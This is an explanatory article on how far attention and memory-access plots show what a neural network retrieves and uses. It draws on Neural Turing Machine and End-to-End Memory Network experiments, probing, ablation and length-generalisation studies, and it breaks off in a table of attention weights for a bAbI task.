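# Attention plots as evidence of what a neural network retrieves

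## What an attention plot records, and the five claims it is used to support

Attention is a mechanism that lets a neural network read selectively from a set of stored items, such as the words of a sentence, the regions of an image or the rows of a memory matrix. For each read, the network computes an attention weight for every item, which is the share of the read that comes from that item. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An attention plot is any picture of these weights.

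Attention plots are easy to make, and people have long used them to explain what a network did. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) traces the practice to the intuitive assumption that the weight on a word measures how much the word matters. If a model answers a question about a story and the plot is bright over the right sentence, people may conclude that the model found the fact there and answered from it. That conclusion combines several claims, and the plot alone settles only one of them.

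### The soft read

A read starts from a query, a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes what the read is for. Every stored item has a key, which is a vector of the same length as the query, and a value vector, which carries the content that the item can contribute. The network multiplies the query and a key entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the item's score, s_i = q · k_i. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

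p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The read is then the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

o = Σ_i p_i v_i

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) uses this form to read from stored sentences. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture behind current language models. It uses the same form but divides each score by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, so that scores don't grow with that number.

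The read is "soft" because every item gets some weight, however small, whereas a hard read picks out particular items. Softness also makes training simple, because a small change in any score makes a small change in the answer. Training can therefore adjust the weights from right and wrong answers alone, without anyone telling the network where to look. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1964 precedent from statistics, an estimator that predicts the value of a new case as a weighted average of known cases. A neural network also learns how to set the weights.

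This example uses a three-sentence story from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) and the question "Where is Mary?" The vectors are invented. The first entry of each key stands for whether the sentence is about Mary, and the second for how late it comes in the story. The query is (2, 2), so it matches late sentences about Mary. The entries of the value vectors stand for bathroom, hallway and office.

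| Slot | Stored sentence | Key | Score | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary went to the bathroom. | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.114 | (3, 0, 0) |
| 2 | John moved to the hallway. | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.042 | (0, 3, 0) |
| 3 | Mary travelled to the office. | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.844 | (0, 0, 3) |

The exponentials of the three scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 54.60. Dividing each by their sum, 64.71, gives the weights. The read is (0.34, 0.13, 2.53). "Office" has the largest entry, and a final layer would turn that into the answer. In a trained network, the entries don't have such clear meanings. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used vectors of 20 or 50 learned numbers.

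### From weights to pictures

A heatmap of this read would be a strip of three cells, two dark and one bright. Most published heatmaps stack many strips. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), each row belongs to one word of the French translation and each column to one word of the English source. The row for "zone" is brightest at "Area", although "Area" comes last in "European Economic Area". Other heatmaps colour the text itself. Chaudhari and colleagues reproduce a restaurant review with "delicious" and "amazing" highlighted.

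An access plot has memory slots along one axis and successive reads along the other. Sukhbaatar and colleagues print one for a network that predicts the next word of a text and makes six reads, or hops, before each prediction. They average the weights over the whole test set and rescale each row so that its largest value is 1. The resulting plot shows that some hops concentrate on recent words and others range over the whole memory. But averaging hides the weights for individual predictions, and rescaling hides their absolute size. A hop that gave each of 100 slots a weight of 0.01 would appear entirely white, the same shade as a weight of 1.

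A transformer gives a much larger choice of what to plot. Each position in the text has its own query, so an attention head produces a table of weights with one row per position, and each layer has many heads working in parallel. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention block, with one block in each of its six encoder layers and two in each of its six decoder layers, for a total of 144 heads. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model that researchers still study, also has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) lists 28 layers of 24 heads for LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model by later standards. In that model, a text of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) yields 672 heatmaps and 33,600 rows of weights.

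No one prints every head's attention map. The tool in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) lets the user pick a layer and one or more heads. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) offers a grid of thumbnails, with layers as rows and heads as columns, but its printed grid for GPT-2 leaves out half the layers and half the heads, showing 36 of the 144 maps. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the other common approach, averaging over heads, layers or both, as standard practice. An average can show a pattern that no single head has. If one head puts all its weight on "Mary" and another puts all its weight on "office", the mean map splits evenly between the two words.

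Drawing any of these plots requires access to the model's internal values while it runs. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as an advantage of attention methods that these values are "directly accessible", which is true for someone who has the model's files. Someone who uses a company's model through a chat window gets only text back and cannot draw the plot.

### Supporting facts, and the difference between faithful and plausible

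Weston and colleagues at Facebook AI Research built the bAbI tasks, which label the sentences needed to answer each question, called supporting facts. These labels make it possible to check whether a model attended to the right sentences. A simulation in the style of an old text adventure moves characters and objects around a few rooms, writes a sentence for each event, and then poses a question. Because the program tracks the state of the simulated world, it can generate both the answer and the supporting facts. In a three-sentence story from the second task, John is in the playground, he picks up a football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is where the football is. Working out the answer, the playground, requires both sentences about John, and the sentence about Bob is a distractor.

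There are 20 such tasks, including counting, negation, simple deduction and finding a path between rooms. *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* (2016) shows that the data files list each answer with the line number of its supporting sentence. According to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), the average story has 6 sentences with one supporting fact in task 1, about 16 sentences with two facts in task 2, and 52 sentences with three facts in task 3. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a typical task has four characters and six locations.

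Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed their network's weights beside these labels, so readers can compare the two directly. How much a match shows depends on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard plausible but unfaithful explanations as potentially the most dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

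Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions with them, even though every map misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They also rule out human labels of the correct evidence, because these record what a model ought to use, and an explanation has to account for wrong answers as well as right ones.

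The supporting facts in bAbI are labels of this sort, even though a program writes them. In the football story, a network that always named the place in the opening sentence would also answer "playground". A match between weights and labels is still some evidence when the network has learned from answers alone, because training then moves weight onto the supporting facts only to the extent that this improves the answers. But the match doesn't show whether a given answer came from those facts.

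Testing faithfulness directly is difficult because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls this an open problem and notes that researchers rely on indirect measures, which can give conflicting results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. It also helps to split the claim "the model used this fact" into parts that can be tested separately.

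### Five claims and their tests

In the example of Mary, the parts are these:

| Claim | What it asserts about the example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The read took most of its weight from slot 3. | Read off the weights. |
| Content | Slot 3 holds the information that Mary is in the office. | Decode the vector in the slot. |
| Contribution | What came out of slot 3 reached the output and favoured "office". | Measure the weighted value vector and follow it to the output. |
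| Dependence | The answer changes if the read from slot 3 changes. | Ablation: remove or blank the read and run the network again. |
| Procedure | The network answers by finding the latest sentence about the person. | Try new inputs on which rival procedures give different answers. |

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses a similar ranking of claims, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), interpretability researchers often make stronger claims than their experiments support.

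An attention plot shows where one head attends on one input. Whether that location also identifies the content retrieved depends on the architecture. In the network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the vector in each slot comes from the words of one sentence and its place in the story, so the slot identifies the sentence. In a transformer, this holds only in the first layer. Each layer adds information from other positions to every position, so heads from the second layer on read mixtures. The label under a column of the heatmap is the word that entered at that position, which may poorly describe what the position holds in later layers.

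In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured how much information from different tokens mixes in BERT, a 12-layer transformer from Google. They ran 408 examples through the model and used gradients to estimate how strongly each vector responded to each input token. The token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, some other token contributed more at 30% of positions. Even so, a learned linear map followed by a search for the nearest match within the same sentence recovered 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's vectors.

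Abdelhalim and colleagues go further. They found that by the middle layers the vectors had moved well away from the original word vectors, and they conclude that maps of deeper layers provide no information about relations between words. The recovery rate in BERT is evidence against so strong a conclusion, because a vector can point in a new direction and still carry its word in a form that a simple function can extract. The researchers have stronger evidence from another test, in which the maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the scores. A map's orderly appearance is therefore weak evidence that it reflects the sentence at all.

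Researchers usually test what a vector contains with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as Mary's whereabouts, from the vector. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be "leftover" from earlier processing. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports experiments in which high probe accuracy for a property did not guarantee that erasing it from the model's vectors would greatly reduce performance.

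How much a probe can decode from a vector may not show how much that vector affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image models that count objects, combined probes with patching, which overwrites a vector with one from another run. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but overwriting them no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting these vectors changed the answer, although probes recovered little from them.

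Contribution concerns what each slot adds to the output of the read. That is the product p_i v_i, which depends on the value vector as well as the weight, and value vectors differ in size. If the value vector in slot 3 were (0, 0, 0.3), the weights and the heatmap would not change, but the read would favour "bathroom". Measuring contribution means computing this product and then following it through the rest of the network, where later layers may amplify or cancel it.

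Brunner and colleagues add a mathematical reason for caution. Different weights can produce the same read, so two heatmaps of one head can look different and have identical consequences. For example, if two positions had identical value vectors, weight could move from one to the other without changing the read. More generally, if there are more positions than a value vector has entries, some combination of the value vectors, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Adding those coefficients to the weights leaves the read unchanged. The new weights must still sum to 1, which uses up one more degree of freedom. They must also stay positive, which a small enough step ensures because the softmax never outputs an exact zero. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so any text of more than 65 tokens in general allows infinitely many sets of weights with the same read.

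Even a large contribution may not determine the answer, because a network usually has a bypass, a path from input to output that skips the read shown in the plot. Sukhbaatar and colleagues add the query to the read before the final layer, so the question can influence the answer directly. If most training questions about Mary had the answer "office", the network could learn to output "office" without using the story. Transformers have a bypass around every attention block, since each block adds its output to its input. Other heads may also carry the same information.

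Attention plots therefore need to be checked by ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses plots to suggest hypotheses and ablation to test them. Ablation also has pitfalls, which Huang documents on GPT-2 small with a simple copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. One natural way to program the removal of a head is to set part of the attention block's output to zero. But the block has already mixed its heads together by that point, so this removes a slice of the mixture. Huang compared this method with a correct version that acts before the mixing. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

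Huang tracked the log-probability of the correct word rather than accuracy, because GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying items right and removing a head could weaken its confidence considerably without changing an answer. On held-out examples, removing one of the top five heads cut the probability of the correct word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence that the network depends on these heads, but poor evidence that they serve copying in particular, because their advantage over random heads shrank when Huang subtracted the damage to an unrelated arithmetic task, and a larger rerun weakened it further. Setting a head to zero also puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, which may account for part of any effect.

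A claim about a network's procedure is the most ambitious of the five, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried yet. Two networks can depend on the same kind of read and still follow different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or failed on both counts. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but improper nesting. Some models classified these strings by counting, others by checking nesting, and a small group of one-layer models by the first symbol alone.

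Attention on the familiar strings predicted well which rule a model would follow. In some models, certain heads distinguished violations, the brackets at which the string had so far closed more brackets than it had opened, from all other brackets. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Li and colleagues then replaced every attention weight with a uniform one. Models whose heads consistently favoured the violations got worse at the nesting rule. Models with a more common type of head, whose preference depended on the last bracket, got better at it, so this attention had been suppressing the rule that it predicted. On familiar strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who had tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

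## The Neural Turing Machine: inferring an algorithm from memory-access plots

The Neural Turing Machine is a neural network with a separate memory that it can read and write. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, built it at Google DeepMind to see whether a network could learn simple algorithms, such as copying or sorting a list, from examples of inputs and correct outputs. They then used access plots, which show the memory locations a trained network reads and writes, to work out which algorithm it followed. Of the five claims, they wanted to make the one about procedure, which they had to infer from the locations in the plots.

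### A memory with read and write heads

The controller is the part of the network that receives the input and produces the output. It accesses a memory matrix through read heads and write heads. In every experiment, the matrix had 128 slots of 20 numbers each. At each step t, a head has an attention weight w_t(i) for every slot i. A read head computes an ordinary soft read, r_t = Σ_i w_t(i) M_t(i), where the value vector M_t(i) is the content of slot i.

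A write head erases and then adds. It emits an erase vector e_t, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a_t, and each slot changes to

M_t(i) = M_{t−1}(i) [1 − w_t(i) e_t] + w_t(i) a_t

where the products run entry by entry. If the weight and the erase entry are both 1, the new number replaces the old one. A slot with weight 0 keeps its content.

Four operations produce the weights, and the first is a lookup by content. The head emits a key vector k_t, which serves as the query does in an ordinary soft read, and a positive number β_t, which controls how sharply the lookup focuses. The content weights w^c_t(i) are the softmax of the scores β_t K[k_t, M_t(i)], where K is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

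A gate g_t between 0 and 1 mixes them with the head's weights from the previous step:

w^g_t(i) = g_t w^c_t(i) + (1 − g_t) w_{t−1}(i)

A shift then moves the weights along the memory. The head emits a share s_t for each permitted move, for example one slot back, no move and one slot forward:

w̃_t(i) = Σ_j w^g_t(j) s_t(i − j)

The slots form a ring, so a step forward from the last slot leads to the first. If the shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a head focused on one slot spreads over three, and further shifts would blur its focus more. The last operation counters this by raising each weight to a power γ_t of at least 1 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With γ_t = 2, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.015, 0.970 and 0.015.

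A head can find a slot by its content, move to a slot next to one it found by content, or shift from its previous position. An access plot shows only the final weights, which can look the same whichever method produced them.

### The copy task

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random 8-bit vectors followed by an end delimiter, then must output the same sequence without further input. Graves and colleagues trained the network on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors. For comparison, they also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network whose only memory is an internal vector that it carries from step to step.

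Their access plot covers a single test sequence and a subset of the slots. During the input, nearly all the write weight falls on one slot at a time, and the focus moves along the memory step by step. During the output, the read head visits the same slots in the same order. The figure also displays the vectors that the network added to memory and the vectors that it read back, and these match. Graves and colleagues summarised what they saw as pseudocode, which amounts to this:

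1. Move the head to a start slot.
2. Until the delimiter arrives, write each input vector to the current slot and step forward by one.
3. Return to the start slot.
4. Read the current slot, output the vector, step forward by one, and repeat.

In their account, the head returns to the start by content lookup and steps forward by shifts.

The plot establishes the location claim for this sequence, and the matching vectors are good evidence about content. In one version of the network, the design is also evidence that the output depends on the memory, because the feedforward controller has no internal state and so has practically nowhere else to store 20 random vectors (160 bits). The other version has an LSTM controller, which could hold the vectors in its internal state instead. The plain LSTM, with no external memory, copied sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly, though it was a much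 larger network.

The pseudocode needs more support than this access plot. A network that had instead memorised 20 separate rules, such as "write the seventh vector to slot 7" and "take the seventh output from slot 7", would produce the same plot for any sequence of up to 20 vectors.

### Longer sequences as a test of the algorithm

The pseudocode works at any length that fits in the memory, while the memorised rules cover only sequences of up to 20 vectors. Graves and colleagues therefore tested the trained network on longer sequences. It copied sequences of 10, 20, 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. In a sequence of 120 vectors, it made a few more local errors and a larger one, in which it output a vector twice and so delayed every later vector by one step. The plain LSTM deteriorated rapidly beyond length 20.

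Success at new lengths is informative because training doesn't require it. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) makes this point about a simpler recurrent network, which is not penalized in training for failing beyond a certain length. The errors are informative too. The duplicated vector is what we would expect from a read head that moves by relative steps and once failed to advance. If each output had been read from a fixed slot, a mistake at one position would not have affected later ones. Copying also failed beyond 128 vectors because the write head returned to its starting point and overwrote the earliest vectors, as would happen if the pseudocode ran on a ring of 128 slots.

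The duplication seems to have been a flaw of that trained network rather than of the architecture. Aleš (2018), in a report with the same main title, *Neural Turing Machines*, trained the feedforward version again and tested it on 10,000 sequences of each length. At length 120, 36 sequences had an error, each a single wrong bit, and no output shifted out of alignment with its target.

Training doesn't always find the algorithm. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, report that the original code was never made public and that many later implementations trained unstably or failed to replicate the results. Their own version learned three of the original tasks, but they tested it only at the lengths used in training. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, trained ten Neural Turing Machines on each of six tasks with inputs of up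 to 40 symbols, then enlarged the memory and tested them on inputs of 41 to 120. Every task had at least one perfect network, but only 35% of all the networks were perfect. So an access plot from one network is weak evidence about what another has learned, even on the same task.

In the original repeat-copy task, longer tests showed that the inferred algorithm lacked a counter that worked outside the training range. The network had to output a sequence a given number of times, up to ten in training, and then emit an end marker. The access plot for a sequence repeated six times shows the read head sweeping through the same slots six times. Graves and colleagues had hoped for something like a programmer's "for loop", and they read the plot as a simple extension of the copy algorithm. When they asked for more than ten repetitions, the network still copied fairly accurately but lost count, emitting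 the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They thought this was probably because the input encoded the count as a single number.

### What a length test can miss

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues applied the length test to 20,910 models, training them on sequences of up to 40 symbols and testing them on sequences of up to 500. They call success "strong evidence" that a network has learned the correct algorithm, but concede that they cannot strictly claim success at arbitrary lengths without extracting and analysing the automata (abstract machines) that the networks implement.

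Testing on longer inputs reveals a wrong procedure only if those inputs contain the cases on which it fails. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with two-layer transformers trained to sort 16 numbers. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and others failed completely. With both layers in place, both kinds had perfect measured accuracy at the training length, but only the models that needed both layers could sort longer lists. The other models had trouble with numbers that lay close together, which are rare among 16 drawn from a wide range but become common as the list grows.

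Long random inputs don't always include enough hard cases. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) studied a network that learned to add and multiply numbers much longer than those in its training set. It added correctly on more than 99% of random test cases, counting any wrong digit as an error. But it typically failed when a binary addition required a carry across more than 20 places. On random inputs, the chance of a carry across k places is 2^−k, so a random test would almost never include one that long.

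No amount of testing can fully confirm an inferred algorithm. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) study controllers that read, write and move on an unbounded grid. They prove that no algorithm can take two such controllers and return an input length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. They also construct a faulty controller for binary addition that matches the correct one step for step on every input of the lengths used in training, but stops too early on longer ones. The faulty controller has 14 internal states, while the correct one has 11.

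The alternative to inferring a program from memory-access plots is to extract it and prove something about it. Papazov and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of at most three digits, and some of the networks added 5,000-digit numbers correctly. From trained networks they extracted tables of states and moves, and they proved that these tables carry out addition and multiplication at every length. The proofs cover only the tables, and extending them to the networks requires assumptions that the researchers could support only by experiment. *Neural Random-Access Machines* (2015) is an early example of the same approach. The researchers analysed by hand the circuits that their model had learned for copying and incrementing, and verified that the circuits work at any length given enough time steps.

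### Associative recall

The associative-recall task shows how someone can correctly identify which memory locations a network accesses and still infer the wrong procedure. The network receives a list of items separated by delimiters, with each item made of three 6-bit vectors. It then receives one item from the list again as a query and has to output the item that followed it. Training lists had two to six items.

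Graves and colleagues plotted a single test episode from a network with an LSTM controller and one head. The query was item 2, and the network correctly output item 3. In the read plot, the head appears to go directly to the three neighbouring slots that hold item 3, and it reads them in order. This is puzzling because content lookup finds slots that resemble the key, and the query contains no information about what is in item 3.

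The explanation came from other records of the same episode. The write weights showed that the network also wrote to memory when a delimiter arrived, although a delimiter carries no data to store. The add vectors showed that it wrote something different each time. And the key for the lookup after the query corresponded to the vector that the network had added at the delimiter following item 2. Graves and colleagues concluded that at each delimiter the network stores a compressed code of the item that has just ended. Numbering the slots in the order of writing gives a layout like this:

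| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| 2–4 | The three vectors of item 1 |
| 5 | Code for item 1 |
| 6–8 | The three vectors of item 2 |
| 9 | Code for item 2 |
| 10–12 | The three vectors of item 3 |

When item 2 arrives as the query, the controller recomputes the item's code and uses it as the key. The lookup finds slot 9, and a shift by one leads to slot 10, where item 3 begins. The lookup and the shift both happen within one step, before the head has its final weights, so the read plot may not show slot 9 even though the search depends on it.

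Results on longer lists also supported the idea that the network had learned a general method. With a feedforward controller, it was nearly perfect on lists of up to 12 items, twice the training maximum. But the access plot came from a network with an LSTM controller, which did worse than the feedforward version on long lists, though still much better than the plain LSTM. The best evidence of generalisation and the detailed account of the mechanism therefore come from different networks, which may have found different solutions.

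### Priority sort and N-grams

For the priority-sort task, Graves and colleagues inferred the network's method from memory-access plots and then tested the inference numerically. The input was 20 binary vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and the network had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. They chose 16 to see whether the network would use a binary heap sort, a standard method that arranges items in a tree. The plots suggested a simpler method, in which the network writes each vector to a position that depends on its priority and then reads the slots in sequence. To check this, they fitted a linear function of the priority to the observed write locations, and the fitted locations closely matched the observed ones.

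The fit is better evidence than a visual impression, but the researchers derived it from the same writes it describes. The linear rule also doesn't explain how the network handles vectors with very similar priorities. If the rule assigned each of 20 random priorities to the nearest of 128 slots, at least two vectors would land in the same slot in about four out of five sequences. The network must either have another way to keep such vectors apart or make errors on them.

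Correct output alone can't show which algorithm a network has learned, since all sorting methods end in the same order. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined a network whose training included the intermediate steps of insertion sort, which builds up a sorted list one item at a time. They applied the network's own output decoder to its internal state after each step. By step 4, half of the 64 test sequences decoded as fully sorted, whereas insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on each, so the network had learned some other sorting method.

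In the N-gram task, the most useful evidence came from a mistake. The network saw a sequence of 200 bits and had to predict each next bit from the five before it. A random table, new for every sequence, gave the probability of a 1 after each of the 32 possible five-bit contexts. The best possible prediction uses counts of what has followed the current context so far:

P(next bit is 1) = (N_1 + ½) / (N_1 + N_0 + 1)

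After a context has been followed by three 1s and one 0, the optimal estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 is 3.5/5, or 0.7. The network came close to this optimum without reaching it. In the access plot of one test sequence, the read head returns to the same slot whenever certain contexts recur, and the write head uses that slot one step later. The vectors that the network adds to memory after a 1 are roughly the opposite of those it adds after a 0. Graves and colleagues postulate that each slot keeps a tally for one context.

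At one point in this sequence, the prediction was clearly wrong. The preceding bits were 01101, but the head appeared to read the slot for 01111. Because the read and the prediction went wrong together, this is stronger evidence of a link between them than a series of correct reads and predictions would be. But it is only one case, and an earlier fault in the controller could have caused both errors. Moving the read weight to the right slot and checking whether the prediction improved would have tested whether the wrong read caused the wrong prediction.

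### Inference without intervention

Graves and colleagues varied the inputs to their networks but never directly changed the memory or the read weights. They also did not train a decoder on the memory slots, as researchers later did with the successor model, the Differentiable Neural Computer. They are suitably cautious, writing that the plots "suggest" an algorithm or that they "believe" pseudocode summarises it. For associative recall, a direct test would have been to swap the codes for items 2 and 4 in memory. If the inferred algorithm is right, the network should then answer a query about item 2 with item 5.

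Later researchers have made this kind of intervention on other models. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) replaced what video models read from memory while leaving the query, the selected locations and the rest of the network unchanged, so an access plot would look the same before and after the swap. SAM 2, a model that tracks objects through a video, depended heavily on the content, and its accuracy score fell from 0.926 to 0.182 when it received another object's memory instead of the right one. A model that predicts future video states also read from the right place, but on two of three datasets it gained essentially as much from the average of memories from the training data as from the correct memory.

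Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, intervened on a version of associative recall. They gave models a list of pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then one of the letters, and the models had to output its number. Corrupting the relevant letter in the list cut the probability of the right answer in a transformer from 100% to 4.8%. They then restored the original internal vector entering the second layer, one position at a time. Restoring it at the number brought the probability back to 100%, while restoring it at the final query left it at 4.3%. The transformer had therefore linked the letter to its number in the first layer, before retrieving the number in the second. In Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, restoring the vector at the number had almost no effect. Restoring it at the query returned the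 probability to its original 90.3%, which shows that Mamba's first layer had already done both the pairing and the retrieval.

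## The End-to-End Memory Network: comparing attention with labelled supporting facts

Graves and colleagues had no record of which slots their networks should read, so they could judge an access plot only by whether it made sense as a program. Sukhbaatar and colleagues could compare the attention weights of their End-to-End Memory Network with the supporting facts labelled in the bAbI stories. The network reads a story several times before it answers. It was not trained on the labels, so its weights could have disagreed with them, and on some tasks they did.

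### Training with and without the labels

Three of the researchers who later built bAbI created the model's predecessor, the Memory Network. As Weston and colleagues describe it, the original version picks two sentences outright. It scores every sentence against the question and takes the best match, then repeats this using the question and the first pick together. Finally, it ranks the possible answer words against the two picks.

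Hard selections like these are not differentiable, so a network can't learn them by backpropagation from answers alone. Weston and colleagues therefore trained the selections directly, using the labelled supporting facts as targets. If such a model's selections match the labels, this shows only that the training worked.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the picks with soft reads and trained their network on questions and answers alone. With 1,000 training questions per task, their best version got about 12% of test answers wrong on average over the 20 tasks, compared with 6.7% for the best Memory Network trained on the labels. They also trained a Memory Network without the labels, using a word-matching rule. The first pick had to share a word with the question, and the second had to share a word with the first pick and another with the answer. That model got 40.2% wrong, so the End-to-End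 network had learned something better than this word matching.

### Three hops

The End-to-End network builds the vectors for a sentence by adding up vectors for its words. It first rescales each word's vector according to the word's position, so that "the office is north of the bedroom" differs from "the bedroom is north of the office". It also adds a learned vector for the sentence's place in the story, counted back from the end. Each hop k is a soft read with its own keys and value vectors. It gives sentence i, whose value vector is c_i^k, the weight p_i^k and adds the result to the query:

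u^(k+1) = u^k + o^k, where o^k = Σ_i p_i^k c_i^k

The words of the question give the first query, u^1. Later queries also include what the network has read so far, so one read can guide the next. After three hops, a matrix W turns the final query into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

answer = softmax(W u^4) = softmax(W (u^1 + o^1 + o^2 + o^3))

The question vector u^1 appears in this sum, so the question can affect the answer without going through any of the three reads. A story sentence can affect the answer only through the reads, because the network stores each sentence separately and keeps no running summary.

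If w_a is the row of W for the word a, the score of that word is

w_a · u^1 + Σ_k Σ_i p_i^k (w_a · c_i^k)

Each term of the double sum is the direct contribution of one sentence through one hop. Anyone with the trained network could compute these terms, but the published heatmaps show only the weights p_i^k.

The network also uses the rows of W as the word vectors from which it builds the value vectors of the third hop. The value vector for "John moved to the hallway" therefore includes a rescaled copy of the vector for "hallway", so reading that sentence in the third hop tends to raise the score of "hallway". It also tends to raise the score of "John", so training has to find vectors that give the place the highest score.

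### Two stories in which the weights match the labels

Sukhbaatar and colleagues print these weights for a question that needs one supporting fact and another that needs two:

| Question and answer | Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Supporting fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is John? Bathroom | Daniel went to the bathroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | no |
| | Mary travelled to the hallway. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
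| | John went to the bedroom. | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 | no |
| | John travelled to the bathroom. | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | yes |
| | Mary went to the office. | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| Where is the milk? Hallway | John dropped the milk. | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| | John took the milk there. | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| | Sandra went back to the bathroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| | John moved to the hallway. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |
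| | Mary went back to the bedroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |

The network answered both questions correctly. For the first, hop 1 splits most of its weight between the two sentences about John, and the later hops concentrate on the more recent one. The second question mentions the milk but not John. The first two hops attend mainly to "John took the milk there", which adds the vector for "John" to the query, and the third attends to the sentence about where John went next.

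This agreement is evidence about how the network answers, because the network never trained on the labels. The architecture makes the evidence stronger. "Hallway" occurs in only one sentence of the printed part of the milk story, and hop 3 gives that sentence all its weight. The only other source for the answer is the bypass, which could supply "hallway" as a default guess. That guess would be the same for every story with this question, and with six possible locations it would be right about one time in six. The network with these weights got only 0.3% of the two-fact questions wrong, so its answers must generally depend on what it reads from the story.

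Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained versions with fewer hops. With 10,000 training questions per task, and all tasks learned together, a network with one hop got 62.0% of the two-fact questions wrong. The error was 1.3% with two hops and 2.3% with three. These questions therefore require a second hop but not a third. This fits the milk story, where the second hop only repeats the first.

These comparisons are between separately trained networks, and the researchers report no intervention on any individual network. A simple test would have been to hold the weights fixed and replace "hallway" with "garden" in the value vector that hop 3 reads. If the network retrieves its answer as the heatmap suggests, it should then output "garden".

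### Wrong answers from the right sentences

The paper's appendix prints one story for each of the 20 tasks, including two that the network got wrong. The example from task 17, on the relative positions of shapes, has two sentences, and both are supporting facts:

| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red square is below the red sphere. | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| The red sphere is below the triangle. | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

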